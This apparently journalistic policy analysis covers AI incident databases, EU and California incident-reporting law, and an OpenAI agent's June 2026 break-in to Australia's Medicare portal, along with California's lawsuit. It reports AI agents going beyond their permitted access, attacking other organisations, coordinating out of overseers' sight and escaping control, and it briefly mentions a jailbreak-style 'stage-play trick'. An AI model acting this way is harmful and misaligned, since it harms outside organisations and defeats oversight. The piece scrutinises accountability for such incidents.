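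These databases are useful for finding precedents. A hospital that wants to buy a transcription tool can look for cases where similar tools invented text, and a developer can turn an old failure into a test. But neither can use the databases to work out how often such failures happen, because the number of recorded cases depends partly on what journalists cover.

Suppose scammers use fake bank messages written by AI to defraud 10,000 people in one year, and the press reports 1% of the cases. A database that includes every article will record 100 cases. The next year the number of victims falls by 20% to 8,000, but the press takes more interest and reports 2% of cases, so the database's count rises by 60% to 160.

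Yearly totals can also mislead because incidents differ greatly in scale. An editor could reasonably enter all of Grok's sexualised images, an estimated three million, as one incident, which would count the same as a single wrongful arrest. The Dutch benefits office's treatment of thousands of families could also be one entry, and there would have been no entry before journalists reported on it.

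Totals for past years also change. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, takes its incident figures from the AI Incident Database. Its 2024 edition reported 123 incidents for 2023. The next edition reported 233 for 2024 and described this as a rise of 56.4%, which implies about 149 for 2023, so about 26 incidents were apparently added to the 2023 total after the first count. Comparing the 2024 figure with the original 2023 figure would give a rise of 89%.

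### What authorities receive

Some laws require companies to report to authorities, so authorities can get information that never reaches the press. The main reporting routes in the EU and California differ in who can use them and in what the authority must do after receiving a report.

| Route | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach of rights or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Take appropriate measures within 7 days |
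| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No fixed deadline for action |
| EU AI Act, Article 89 | Downstream providers, which build systems on another company's model | Suspected breaches of the Act | None | No deadline or guaranteed decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel, a group of independent experts | A specific EU-wide risk, or a model that should face the stricter rules | None | Inform the member states' AI Board of any measures; investigation is optional |
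| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Review the report |
| California's SB 53 | Any member of the public | Critical safety incidents | None | Nothing; review is optional |

Under the AI Act, a hospital or employer that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, then the authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73, which covers the reporting of these incidents, formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But like the right to an explanation under Article 86, it depends on the postponed high-risk rules, so it may not apply yet.

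Developers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. Under the code of practice, for example, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model and ten days to report a death. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Companies that sign the code also agree to look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and incident databases, and to tell users and other third parties how to report one.

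None of these incident duties would cover the stage-play trick before it caused harm. The charity that built its debt-advice chatbot on Larkspur could complain under Article 89, but only if it had reason to think Larkspur's developer had broken the Act. It would have to set out the facts, the rules concerned and its reasons. The researcher could take the trick to the scientific panel, though she can't require the panel to consider it. A trick that works on five of six chatbots might count as a specific risk across the EU, and an alert from the panel could lead the AI Office to request documents or evaluate the models itself.

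California's channel is open to her but has a high threshold. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

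Members of the public and developers submit reports through the same confidential portal, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Under the statute's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, Cal OES "shall review" developers' reports but "may review" those from the public. Staff therefore don't have to investigate every complaint about a chatbot, but a careful outside report could legally go unread.

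Outsiders cannot yet check how the channel is working. Cal OES gives no count of reports on its page about the portal, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) noted that these measures "stop short of full public visibility". Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary each year.

California said the Hugging Face breach, in which hundreds of AI agents attacked another company, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto his earlier, broader bill. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes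 effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but this helps only with events the law covers.

OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to make developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would help developers notice such breaches, but the law would also need a deadline for telling the victims.

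### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency didn't know about the break-in and needed information that OpenAI had.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. The agent got into Medicare's statistics portal after failing to get non-public data from a different health agency. The portal mostly provides aggregate figures for researchers, but the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Medicare agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent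 reached patients' records or credentials.

Accounts date the breach to 18 or 19 June. Both can be right, because it happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

| Stage | Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
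| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 4 |
| Prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of agent runs. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI started this review of misaligned activity after the attacks on Hugging Face and others had made headlines. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) also reports that OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August. The company therefore has some excuse for the first 54 days, though better monitoring might have caught the agent in June, about three weeks before OpenAI's agents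 attacked Hugging Face.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew which agency its agent had entered and somebody else could still have found the weakness. If the EU code had applied and the incident had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had until about 17 August to report it. It might not have counted as serious, since the Australian government called the impact low.

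OpenAI then emailed a public inbox for cybersecurity tips at 2.42 a.m., and staff found the message during their daily sweep almost 36 hours later. The agency took four more days to confirm the vulnerability, partly because of a weekend. Neither delay is shocking for an ordinary tip, but OpenAI was reporting that its own system had broken into a government website. It could also have telephoned the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity specialists, who didn't hear of the break-in until 15 September.

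News also spread slowly within the government. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, after someone in the minister's office asked whether anyone had told it. The agency's security chief said that staff had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem. Like OpenAI, he wanted to control when the public found out, and he planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

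At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner. OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Australia had been relying on the company's willingness to report itself. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

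By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on the review, which covered about 50 petabytes of data. The size of the task makes some delay understandable, and Kwon rightly concluded that a company should warn people even with partial information. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

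### Did outside reports lead to California's lawsuit?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models, and of creating a public nuisance by letting its agents threaten other people's computers. He is relying on consumer protection and nuisance law, which don't require anyone to have died or been injured. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

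Outside reports played a part, mostly by exposing the events behind the case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it didn't know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint adds that OpenAI "and third parties" have since identified similar attacks. It also mentions foreign government databases holding health information, which fits the Medicare case, although Australia described the portal as non-sensitive.

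Other outsiders made it harder for AI companies to keep incidents quiet. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, describes one late disclosure, in which OpenAI waited weeks to acknowledge that its agents had used a German wiki to coordinate. On 16 September OpenAI published new rules for disclosing such incidents and promised to favour openness even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered.

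It is much less clear that a report to the state started the case. Reuters, the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times do not mention a tip through SB 53's portal in their accounts of the filing. They trace the case to the Hugging Face attack, which was already public, and to Bonta's own investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates his first subpoena to September, while International Business Times UK mentions one in October. The complaint refers to more than one subpoena, so both may be correct.

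OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called these "80 known incidents", but they are the company's own count of lost control, and nobody has confirmed that each one was an attack on an outsider. An ordinary researcher could not have produced this figure. The state says that even with subpoenas it received little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

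OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the state was singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports. Anthropic's July disclosure that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations gives some support to the claim that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

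Bonta's office is still asking anyone with relevant information to contact it through its website. Someone who knows of an AI agent that entered a company's computers without injuring anyone may do better to report it there than through the SB 53 portal, because the attorney general is already looking for such cases.
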